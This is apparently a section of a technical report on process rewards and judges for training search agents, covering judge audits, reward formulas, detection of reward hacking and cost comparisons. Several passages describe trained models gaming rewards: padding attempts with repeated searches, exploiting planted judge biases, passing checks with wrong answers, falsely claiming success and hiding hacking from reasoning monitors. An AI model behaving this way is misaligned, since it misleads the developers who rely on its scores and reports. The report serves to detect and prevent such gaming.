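This audit is a suggestion based on this evidence, not an established procedure. It starts with 40 groups of eight attempts from the current agent. In half of the groups, every attempt should have earned the same outcome reward, so that the judge alone determines the advantages. Grading every attempt three times takes 960 grades, compared with 15,360 to grade each attempt once in a training run the size of ARBOR's, which has 1,920 groups.

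The repeated grades show how much of the spread within a group is real. If $s^2$ is the variance of single grades across a group and $n^2$ is the variance when the judge regrades the same attempt, the real share is

$$\frac{s^2 - n^2}{s^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.05 across the group and 0.04 when the same attempt is regraded, 36% of the variance in grades reflects real differences between attempts. Averaging three grades per attempt would raise this share to 63%.

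| Check | What to run | Pause training if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Three grades per attempt, at the training temperature and without cached replies | Less than half the spread is real, even after averaging |
| Position (for pairwise judging) | 100 pairs from the same groups, in both orders | Position bias exceeds 0.10 |
| Second judge | The same 100 pairs, with a judge from another company | Kappa is below 0.4 |
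| Rubric writer | Three new rubrics for each of 20 queries | The typical rank correlation within a group is below 0.5 |
| Different queries | Three common behaviours, each in matched attempts at 20 queries | A person can't justify most of the opposed preferences |
| Correctness | 100 pairs in which people have chosen the better attempt | The judge agrees with them less than 60% of the time |

The limit for position bias comes from Norman and colleagues' checklist. An unbiased judge would exceed it by chance in less than 1% of such tests. The other limits are rough starting points. With 100 pairs, 60% agreement is barely distinguishable from guessing, so a judge near that level should be tested on more pairs before it is used for training.

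If a check fails, the team can try averaging more grades, changing the judge or rewording the criteria, then repeat that check before resuming. It should also repeat the audit during training with new attempts, because the agent may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Each time, the team should regrade a fixed set of old attempts as well. Providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, and a change in the old attempts' scores would show that the judge has changed.

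## Preventing agents from gaming step scores

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. With step scores, it can happen because the developer used a bad formula to combine sound scores into a reward, or because the judge accepts false claims and gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the other.

### How a sum pays for extra steps

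Suppose a verifier gives 0.8 to a useful search and 0.5 to a harmless repeat, and the developer adds all the step scores to the outcome reward. Take a group of four attempts at the Tokarev question:

| Attempt | Outcome | Sum of step scores | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two useful searches, right answer | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | −0.52 |
| The same, plus three repeats | 1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | +0.73 |
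| Two useful searches, wrong answer | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.36 |
| The same, plus six repeats | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | +1.15 |

Each step score is defensible on its own, but training reinforces the longest failed attempt most and suppresses the efficient successful one. If most step scores were negative, the agent would instead gain by stopping early.

Some methods in earlier sections limit this problem. DRACO divides a fixed total among the steps, and TRCA mainly rewards newly satisfied items.

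### Potentials and minimums

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives each state a number called its potential, $\Phi$, and pays the agent for the change:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first search, 0.9 after the second and 0 once the attempt ends, shaping adds 0.2 for each search and subtracts 0.9 for the final answer. The total is −0.5, the negative of the starting potential, however many steps the agent adds. Every attempt at a query starts from the same state, so shaping can't change which attempt has the highest total reward.

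For the same reason, shaping does nothing if the developer adds up the bonuses and gives GRPO one reward per trajectory, because the bonuses have the same total for every trajectory in the group and cancel out. Shaping helps only when training credits steps separately. Even then, a poor potential can produce misleading signals about individual steps while the agent is learning.

Developers can also replace the sum of the step scores with the minimum, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues propose for reasoning models in *Stop Summation* (2025). Adding the lowest step score to the outcome score gives the four attempts above rewards of 1.8, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Both successes now earn more than both failures, and repeats lower the reward.

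Using the minimum step score also has weaknesses. After one repeat has lowered the minimum to 0.5, five more repeats do not lower it further. A single error by the judge can also lower the score of a good attempt. If the judge wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good steps, about 10% of faultless two-step attempts will contain such an error, compared with 64% of faultless 20-step attempts, so an agent trained this way may learn to avoid long investigations.

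### Tying step scores to the outcome

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, combine the two kinds of reward at every step before the last:

$$r_t = \hat{r}_t + R - 1$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the step's score from 0 to 1, and $R$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. The reward for the final answer is just $R$. In a successful attempt, a useful search gets +0.8 and a repeated one gets +0.5. In a failed attempt, they get −0.2 and −0.5, so adding more searches no longer raises the total reward.

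Padding a success still does. If a harmless step has score $s$ and the agent's chance of success is $p$, the step earns $s + p - 1$ on average. A repeat scored at 0.5 therefore pays once the agent succeeds more than half the time, so the incentive grows as the agent improves. The formula also gives D's good searches a negative reward, because no step in a failed attempt can earn a positive one. (Xu and colleagues train with Proximal Policy Optimization, so a step's advantage also depends on what the second network expected.)

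In practice, their agent didn't pad. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model searched more often early in training, then settled at one valid search per query. They also compared ways of combining the rewards, using exact match averaged over three sets of questions:

| How the rewards enter training | Average |
|---|---|
| Raw step scores and outcome, without normalisation | 38.4% |
| Step scores rescaled so that their sum matches the outcome's scale | 43.6% |
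| Sum of step scores added to the outcome | 44.6% |
| Xu and colleagues' formula | 49.1% |

Search-R1, trained on outcomes alone, averages 42.9% on the same three sets, so the simple sum didn't visibly reduce final accuracy here. These questions need few searches, which leaves little room for padding. The step scores came from a small model trained for the purpose, which labelled only 61.3% of test examples correctly, compared with 59.0% before training. The formula's benefit therefore didn't depend on a strong judge.

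### TRACE: paying for changes in estimated value

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, pay an agent when a tool call makes the right answer easier to predict. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the trajectory up to each tool result and calculates how probable the reference answer is. The remaining gap $d_k$ is minus the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus 0.1. The credit for a tool call is

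$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap gives a credit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whether the gap was large or small. The credits telescope, so their total depends only on the first and last gaps. If one search widens the gap and the next returns it to its earlier size, the two credits cancel.

A search for a university may earn little until the agent opens the right page, so in training each call gets a weighted average of the credits for itself and the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose the gap starts at 4.0 and the agent repeats its first search before finding the founding year:

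| Tool call | Gap afterwards | One-step credit | Three-call average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the university | 2.0 | +0.69 | +0.89 |
| Repeats that search | 2.0 | 0 | +1.02 |
| Searches for the founding year | 0.2 | +2.30 | +2.30 |

The repeat scores 0 under the one-step rule but +1.02 under the averaged rule, because it comes just before a useful search. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged rule no longer telescopes exactly.

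They multiply this credit by 0.2 and add it to the outcome advantage. The last three calls also get a share of the outcome. If D makes its two searches without repeating one and has an outcome advantage of −1, the searches get −0.97 and −0.86, so training still suppresses them. If every attempt in the group fails, the outcome advantage is 0 and the same searches get +0.28 and +0.46.

| Average over four research benchmarks | 4-billion-parameter Qwen | 30-billion-parameter Qwen |
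|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| TRACE | 34.0% | 38.1% |

TRACE's results depend on its settings. On one benchmark, the smaller model scored 30.0% with GRPO and 35.6% with TRACE, but only 28.9% with TRACE's longest averaging window and 31.1% with its heaviest weight on step credit. Each score comes from a single training run. The agent trained with TRACE also began making longer runs sooner than the one trained with GRPO. Its accuracy rose too, so at least some of the extra calls were probably useful.

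TRACE needs a short answer that the developer already knows. A lucky guess like A's makes no tool calls, so it gets no step credit and keeps its full outcome advantage. An agent could also list several plausible years in a search. The frozen model reads the agent's queries along with the results, so this could make the right year more predictable. The experiments don't address this possible exploit.

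### When the judge gives false credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a policy trains against a judge that makes errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with per-query rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

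The exploitation rate was calculated every 25 training steps from the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. It is the share of these criteria, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel's majority (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
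|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate overstates exploitation because random judge errors also create new credits. If a judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion 10% of the time, independently at each check, 9% of unmet criteria become newly credited between checks even when the policy hasn't changed. As real improvements run out, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits, so the rate rises.

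Other results give better evidence of hacking. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended. Each configuration had only one training run, but 14- and 32-billion-parameter medical policies showed the same pattern with the weak judge.

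Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three causes made up nearly the same shares for both. Developers can reduce errors from partly met criteria by splitting those criteria. For example, "Identifies Tokarev's university and retrieves its founding year" should be two criteria, so that an agent that does only one can't get credit for both.

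### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A strong judge didn't prevent every kind of hacking. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the reference panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

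Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rubrics mostly reward inclusion. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false. This evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether adding more negative criteria would fix the problem. The panel's preferences without a rubric may also be biased, for example by answer length.

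The study graded finished answers, not agent steps, so its rates may not apply to agents, but the causes probably do. The criterion "Retrieves a passage naming the university" rewards the presence of a passage, so an agent loses nothing by retrieving five more unless another criterion addresses waste. Grading each step also gives a judge more chances to make mistakes. But a search result is harder to fake than a sentence in an answer because it comes from outside the agent.

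### Planting a bias to watch it spread

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began or which of a judge's biases caused it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed where both are known. One judge grades each answer normally. A second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a planted feature, such as self-praise, a blessing, certain words or a particular format. The policy trains on the combined score, and the researchers track the normal score separately.

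A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight training settings. The study defines the start of hacking as the point when the two scores have diverged and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
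| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones early in training. Within each dataset, the policy exploited a feature sooner when it tended to appear in good answers. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern matters for agents because successful attempts at hard questions often include many searches. An agent might therefore quickly discover that a judge gives higher scores for more searching.

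Hacking also damaged the policy's abilities. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues then built a detector, a language model agent that reads training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and combined scores, but not the normal score or the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears and narrows down when it began to spread. Over the six runs, the best version's estimate was off from the reference onset by 20 training steps on average, mostly because of one run where the onset was gradual. General coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Monitors that judged each training step separately missed three of the six cases.

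All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted feature, which was easy to recognise once found. An agent that makes slightly too many searches would be harder to catch.

### What training records can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when a rising reward can hide falling correctness. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check accepts or rejects each response. They assume that the check never changes and never rejects a correct response. If it accepts a share $p$ of responses, and a share $q$ of the accepted ones are wrong, the share of correct responses is

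$$p(1-q)$$

Suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 during training while $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.55. The reward goes up, but correct responses fall from 35% to 31.5%. In general, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is what the policy loses as errors make up more of the accepted responses, and the right side is what it gains from higher acceptance.

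Wrong responses that a judge accepts can reinforce themselves, because the more common they are among accepted responses, the more they contribute to the next update. An update that favours correct responses over rejected ones can favour these wrong responses even more if they share features with the correct ones. In a simple simulation, reward and correctness both improved when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout. Developers therefore have good reason to correct a judge's errors before training starts.

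Moya and colleagues also tested a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on replacing a string of digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture that included copied hints, so it had learned the shortcut before GRPO began. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its responses passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

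They prove that the training record alone can't reveal such errors in general. The policy could write the same responses, and the check could accept the same ones, in two situations where every accepted response is correct in one but some are wrong in the other. The rewards, gradients and logs would be identical, so no monitor that relies only on them could tell the two situations apart.

This is consistent with the success of Wang and colleagues' detector, because a language model has outside knowledge, such as that self-praise doesn't make an answer better. Mahmoud and colleagues found another useful signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability the policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's reward peaked. Neither method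 is guaranteed to work, and both could miss an error that the language model doesn't detect.

The reliable remedy is to audit some accepted responses for correctness. Moya and colleagues add a correction that makes audited errors less likely, after removing the part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so the probability taken from errors goes to correct responses. The correction raised accuracy to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Their proof requires the audits to cover all the errors, so it doesn't apply to the second result. In agent training, a known final answer is enough to audit each attempt's outcome, but someone still has to audit the steps.

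### Checking claims against the record

A judge that relies on an agent's account of its own work is easy to exploit. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, a verifier that checks each claim before using it to grade. It examines the final state of the environment, such as saved files and account settings, and the execution trace, which records the agent's actions and their results.

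In one example, an agent had to add up a user's February spending and update a report. It replied that the report was done. SAURON handles a criterion about the Amazon total as follows:

1. An investigator model searches the state and the trace with queries that return only small extracts. It finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved.
2. It submits each finding as a claim with an exact location.
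3. A separate verifier retrieves the content at that location. A program compares exact values, and another model call checks claims that need interpretation, seeing only the claim and the cited passage.
4. The investigator proposes a verdict, and a final check accepts it only if the verified claims support it. Here the totals differ, so the report fails the criterion.

With a suitable rubric, this procedure could catch both problem cases in the Tokarev group. For A, there would be no search result to support a claim that the agent had looked anything up. For D, the cited passage would contradict a claim that the university was founded in 1940.

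Sanayei and colleagues compared verifiers' verdicts with human labels on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON's F1 score for finding unmet criteria was 0.96, against 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest competing verifier. Gandalf doesn't read the trace by default. On criteria about the agent's process, SAURON scored 0.97 and Gandalf scored 0.90.

They also planted faults in 637 attempts and paired each attempt with a clean version. The faults included false claims of success and shortcuts that only looked like the requested work.

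| Verifier | Faults detected | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, given the full trace | 74% | 7% |

Real errors were harder to identify. On TRAIL, a set of recorded agent runs in which people had marked the errors, SAURON found both the place and the type of 44% of errors in web research and 10% in software repair. The other verifiers reached at most 25% and 6%.

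Access to the trace seems to matter more than checking the claims. Removing the trace lowered SAURON's F1 by 0.15, while removing claim checking lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. But those tests used a fixed set of attempts, and claim checking might matter more against an agent that had learned to mislead the judge during training. Sanayei and colleagues haven't yet used SAURON as a training reward. Grading cost about $3 per task, so for now SAURON may be better suited to auditing a sample of attempts than to grading every one.

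Sanayei and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning can learn to hide reward hacking from it. This is a reason to base rewards on actions and tool results and to use the written reasoning only to detect problems.

### Signs to monitor during training

A developer should compare several metrics on a fixed set of queries at each saved version of the agent, because no single metric can distinguish real progress from gaming of the step scores.

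| Sign | How to check it | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts get longer but success doesn't improve | Plot steps per attempt separately for successes and failures | The reward pays for extra steps |
| Repeated calls become more common | Count searches that return nothing new | The reward pays for extra steps |
| Step scores rise while the success rate stays flat or falls | Plot both, and compare step scores in successful and failed attempts | The judge gives false credit, or its criteria don't help with the task |
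| A second judge rejects more of the new credits | Regrade newly passed criteria with a stronger judge, and again with the training judge to measure noise | The judge gives false credit |
| Judges prefer the new agent with the rubric but the old one without it | Compare attempts by both agents, with and without the rubric | The rubric leaves something out |
| High-scoring attempts start to share a phrase or routine | Read the top attempts from early and late in training side by side | The agent has found a bias in the judge |

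The developer should also audit a random sample of high-scoring steps against the tool results, because the other checks would miss an error that both judges share. Even if 100 audited steps contain no false credit, the true rate of false credit could still be about 3%.

When several signs of gaming appear together, the developer can look for the version where they began, return to an earlier one and fix the reward before continuing training. Lowering the weight on step scores may slow the damage, but the agent would still get more reward for doing the wrong thing.

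## Comparing costs and choosing a method

A grader has to grade every attempt in a training run, so its cost matters as well as its resistance to gaming. ARBOR's published settings make it possible to compare the methods' costs on one run.

### One training run, counted in calls

Liu and colleagues sampled 15,360 trajectories in 1,920 groups of eight and capped each trajectory at 12 agent turns. The figures below use an assumed average of five turns per trajectory, or 76,800 turns in total.

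| Method | Calls or runs during training | What each one involves |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Monte Carlo continuations for every turn | 614,400 | The agent finishes the task again, with new searches |
| One judge call per turn | 76,800 | A judge reads the attempt up to that turn |
| Pairwise judging with two rubrics | 30,720 to 61,440 | A judge reads two whole attempts |
| One judge call per trajectory | 15,360 | A judge reads one whole attempt |
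| Rules written before training | 0 | Ordinary code checks each turn |

The pairwise row assumes 8 to 16 comparisons per group for each rubric, because the number of comparisons in ARBOR grows in proportion to group size. Comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons per group for each rubric, or 107,520 calls.

A continuation costs much more than a judge call because it can take several agent turns. In a five-turn attempt, a continuation from the end of the first turn takes four more turns, one from the end of the second takes three more, and so on. Nothing follows the final answer, so a developer can skip the 122,880 continuations for final turns. The rest still add 1,228,800 agent turns, 16 times as many as the training run itself. With $n$ continuations per turn and $T$ turns per attempt, the multiple is

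$$\frac{n\,(T-1)}{2}$$

Running eight continuations from the end of each turn in a 15-turn attempt generates 56 times as many turns as the attempt itself, if every continuation also ends at turn 15. A developer would therefore label only a sample of attempts this way and train a verifier on them.

Writing rubrics also takes calls. A per-query rubric needs one call per question, or at most 1,920 here. DRACO's procedure needs one call for the instruction, one for each attempt and one to merge the results. With eight attempts per group, that is ten calls per group and 19,200 in total, more than the 15,360 needed to grade each attempt once.

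ARBOR's shared store saves less than its small size suggests, because each draft has to pass a test before it can enter:

| Work on the store | Calls | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting criteria | 1,070 to 1,190 | One per group, except groups that are all correct or all wrong |
| Testing drafts | 8,500 to 57,300 | One to three drafts per call, 8 to 16 comparisons each |
| Merging drafts | Up to 450 | One for every eight drafts that pass |

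Testing drafts could therefore take almost as many calls as scoring the attempts. Altogether, ARBOR would need roughly 40,000 to 120,000 calls.

### From calls to dollars

The number of calls is a poor guide to cost, because some calls are much longer than others. Gandhi and colleagues' September 2026 paper lists GPT-5.4 at \$2.50 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens, and Qwen3.6-27B at \$0.289 and \$0.90. To compare the methods using invented token counts, suppose each turn, including its search results, adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and each verdict or agent message takes 200 tokens.

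| Method | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per trajectory | \$430 | \$47 |
| One judge call per turn | \$1,380 | \$147 |
| Pairwise judging with two rubrics | \$1,630 to \$3,260 | \$183 to \$366 |
| Monte Carlo continuations for every turn | – | \$2,350, plus the price of 737,280 searches |

Pairwise judging takes fewer calls than judging every turn, but it costs more because each call includes two whole attempts. The last row is based on the price of Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, so a smaller agent would cost less. Many providers give a discount when a call starts with the same text as an earlier one. This would help most with per-turn judging and continuations, which resend the earlier turns each time.

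Actual costs are in the same range. In the DRACO experiments, using GPT-5.4 as the judge cost \$1,607 over 100 training steps of 96 attempts each, or about \$0.17 per attempt, including both writing and applying the rubrics. AppWorld attempts averaged about 19 turns before training and 15 after, so a five-turn search attempt should cost less. If cost is proportional to the number of turns, judging 15,360 search attempts would cost about \$690 to \$870.

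Using the agent's own model as judge cut DRACO's bill by a factor of five, to \$316. That model's tokens were 9 to 17 times cheaper, but it reasoned before every answer and scored each attempt three times, which offset part of the saving.

Methods that train their own grader require computing time instead. Tian and colleagues report that, with the Qwen model, ARCO trained on step scores for between 1 hour 22 minutes (on HotpotQA) and 15 hours 29 minutes (on MuSiQue) before reaching its best saved version. Some of the difference is expected, because MuSiQue allows six searches rather than three and the rubric model runs at every step.

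However, these times also depend on when the best version happened to appear. A run with one criterion per step took 2 hours 19 minutes, while a run with nine took 1 hour 23 minutes, even though nine criteria take longer to write. The times therefore give a rough idea of how long a project takes, but they don't measure the cost of scoring each step.

Training can also make an agent cheaper to use. DRACO's trained agent needed fewer turns than the untrained model, so running it once on the 168 standard AppWorld test tasks cost \$8.27 instead of \$10.77 at the September 2026 prices. That saves about 1.5 cents per task, so recovering the \$1,607 spent on judging would take about 108,000 tasks. The agent's runs were no shorter on the banking tasks, which were not part of training. For most developers, the higher success rate will therefore matter more than the saving.

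### When a trained verifier becomes cheaper

A verifier has a high fixed cost and a low cost per attempt, while a judge has almost no fixed cost. If $F$ is the cost of labelling the data and training the verifier, $j$ is the judge's cost per attempt and $v$ is the verifier's, the verifier becomes cheaper after

$$N^{*} = \frac{F}{j - v}$$

attempts. Suppose the developer labels 2,000 five-turn attempts with eight continuations per turn. At the Qwen price this costs about \$306, and searches and training might bring the total to \$500. The verifier reads each attempt once and scores all its turns, for about \$0.003.

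| Judge that the verifier replaces | Judge's cost per attempt | Attempts to break even | Runs of ARBOR's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, every turn | \$0.090 | 5,700 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4, once per attempt | \$0.028 | 20,000 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, every turn | \$0.0096 | 75,000 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, once per attempt | \$0.0031 | 2.8 million | 181 |

A verifier recovers its cost within one run if it replaces an expensive judge called at every turn, but it may never do so if a cheap judge is good enough.

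If retraining requires new labels, the verifier must break even again each time. With a full set of new labels for each run, it would cost about \$545 per run. That is less than the \$1,380 for GPT-5.4 at every turn, but more than the \$430 for one GPT-5.4 call per attempt or the \$147 for Qwen at every turn.

A developer can lower the fixed cost by training the verifier on complete trajectories, as Xi and colleagues do. GRPO already produces thousands of trajectories with known outcomes, so this may need no extra sampling. The \$500 would then fall to little more than the cost of training the verifier. Keeping the verifier up to date would also be cheap, since every training step supplies new data.

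These break-even points assume that the verifier and the judge are equally useful, and the evidence on this is mixed. Xi and colleagues used their verifier to train a 3-billion-parameter agent on BabyAI and TextCraft, and reported steadier improvement than with verifiers trained only on outcomes or simple step values. But when Tian and colleagues used the same method with a frozen verifier for search agents, it did worse than outcome rewards on HotpotQA.

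### Whether step feedback is worth paying for

The money spent on judging could instead buy more attempts. With the same token counts and Qwen price, generating all 15,360 attempts costs about \$103, excluding searches and weight updates. Judging every turn with GPT-5.4 costs 13 times as much. A fair baseline would give outcome-only training the same total budget and let it sample more attempts or train for longer. The ARBOR and DRACO experiments compare methods over the same number of training steps, so they don't show which method works best for a given budget.

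More attempts can also replace the groups in which every reward is the same. These made up 41% to 48% of groups in the ARBOR runs, so getting 1,920 useful groups would mean sampling 1.7 to 1.9 times that many. At the same prices, the extra attempts would cost \$70 to \$95 plus the cost of their searches. This is cheaper than most of the judging options, but discarding uniform groups didn't reliably improve accuracy in the ARBOR study.

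Developers have had doubts about step feedback for some time. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI explained in its *DeepSeek-R1* report why it had not used a process reward model to train its reasoning model. It gave three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process.

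The report concluded that such models were useful for ranking answers or guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the resources they required.

The first reason is weaker for agents, because each tool call marks the end of a turn. The second still holds, since even the best grader on AgentProcessBench disagreed with the human label on 18% of steps. In Choudhury's experiment, success fell while the verifier's scores kept rising, which supports the third. Later methods such as ARCO keep updating the grader during training, which helps with outdated scores but requires the second model and the complicated process that DeepSeek-AI wanted to avoid.

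Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards. The extra data it needs grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, for example with the square of that number, rather than exponentially. The result assumes that the training data cover the situations a good policy would encounter. Data from an agent that always guesses and never searches don't meet this condition.

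The theorem describes how the need for data grows, so it doesn't give the cost of a particular project. For a 20-step task, a factor of the number of steps squared would be 400, which could make outcome-only training too expensive. Still, the result suggests that when outcome-only training does much worse than step-level training, a better algorithm might close some of the gap without step labels.

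They also proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an ideal process reward. For a task that ends in success or failure, a step's advantage is how much it changes the policy's chance of success. A lucky guess at the Tokarev question therefore gets as much total credit as careful research.

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, presents experimental evidence for step feedback in agents that retrieve documents before answering. Its method, ReasonRAG, explores a tree of possible steps, scores them by the outcomes they lead to, and trains the agent to prefer the better steps using direct preference optimization. The paper reports better results than Search-R1 on five benchmarks, with about 5,000 training examples instead of 90,000.

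Training on fewer examples doesn't necessarily take less computation. Under the five-turn assumption, labelling an attempt with eight continuations per turn takes 17 times as many agent turns as the attempt alone. At that rate, 5,000 labelled attempts would take as much sampling as 85,000 unlabelled ones. This is only an illustration, because ReasonRAG uses tree search, which would take a different amount of computation. The methods compared also differ in both training algorithm and reward, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from step feedback.

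The 2026 results don't settle whether step feedback is better than outcome-only training. ARCO, ARBOR and DRACO each outperformed outcome-only training in their own papers, but several process-reward baselines did worse than it in the ARCO and ARBOR experiments. If a program can check the final result, step feedback should therefore be compared with outcome-only training and used only if the improvement justifies the extra resources.

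### Where a strong judge matters most

A developer who can't afford a strong judge for everything can use one for only the hardest part of the work. To identify that part, Gandhi and colleagues took the prompts they had sent to GPT-5.4 during a DRACO run and gave them to the agent's own model, using a single call without reasoning.

| Task | Agent's own model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a rubric | Gave the same verdict as GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of 60,689 judgements | Always answering "pass" would match 72.0% |
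| Writing criteria | Produced 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria | GPT-5.4 reproduced 43% of its own from a different attempt at the same task |
| Merging criteria | Kept 15.3 per group | GPT-5.4 kept 6.3 |

The cheaper model was much better at applying criteria than at writing or merging them. Many of the extra criteria it kept were ones that every attempt passed, so they would only add judging work.

This suggests using the strong model to write criteria and the cheap one to apply them. That would save the most with a fixed rubric, because the strong model has little to do once training starts. It would save less with DRACO's procedure, which writes new criteria from every attempt. Gandhi and colleagues didn't train an agent with this division of work, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

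The cheap judge would also need monitoring. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 marked as failed, and this share rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. Comparing a sample of its verdicts with the strong model's throughout the run would show whether it was becoming too lenient.

### Choosing from observable facts

A short pilot with outcome rewards can give a developer most of the information needed to choose a method. From 200 groups of attempts, the developer can estimate the share in which every attempt gets the same reward to within about seven percentage points, and can read some of the attempts to see whether they fail in similar ways. If no program can check outcomes, people can grade a small sample instead.

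The choices below are untested judgements based on the available evidence. Developers should start with the outcome rows, because a reliable outcome check may make the other choices unnecessary.

| What the developer finds | Reasonable choice | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check outcomes, and most groups contain different rewards | Use outcome rewards alone, and spend spare money on more attempts | On HotpotQA, both outcome-only agents beat every process method that Tian and colleagues tested except ARCO | Moderate for short search tasks, weak for long ones |
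| A program can check outcomes, but about 40% or more of groups have identical rewards | Compare extra sampling with a small process score added to the outcome | ARBOR beat GRPO by 2.0 to 4.2 points | Moderate to weak: three model sizes, but no repeated training runs |
| No program can check outcomes | Write criteria for each task and trace the verdicts to steps | DRACO averaged 55.7%, against 51.0% with an outcome reward | Moderate: a controlled comparison, but one training run per method |
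| The developer can restore states cheaply | Consider Monte Carlo labels for a sample, if the verifier will see enough use to break even | Monte Carlo verifiers worked in the tests by Xi and colleagues, but cost more than their alternative and did slightly worse | Moderate for choosing actions at run time, weak for training |
| The developer can't restore states | Train a verifier on complete trajectories, or use a judge | Choudhury's method raised success in ALFWorld from 64.9% to 88.1% | Moderate in simulation, weak for live services |
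| Tasks are similar, and the environment reports results in a fixed format | Write rules before training | TRCA led the next best method by about three points on WebShop | Moderate: three random seeds, but weaker results on search |
| Tasks are similar, but results are ordinary text | Try a short fixed rubric first, then a shared store | Reusing rubrics added 1.0 to 2.7 points in ARBOR | Weak: no direct test of a fixed rubric against the store |
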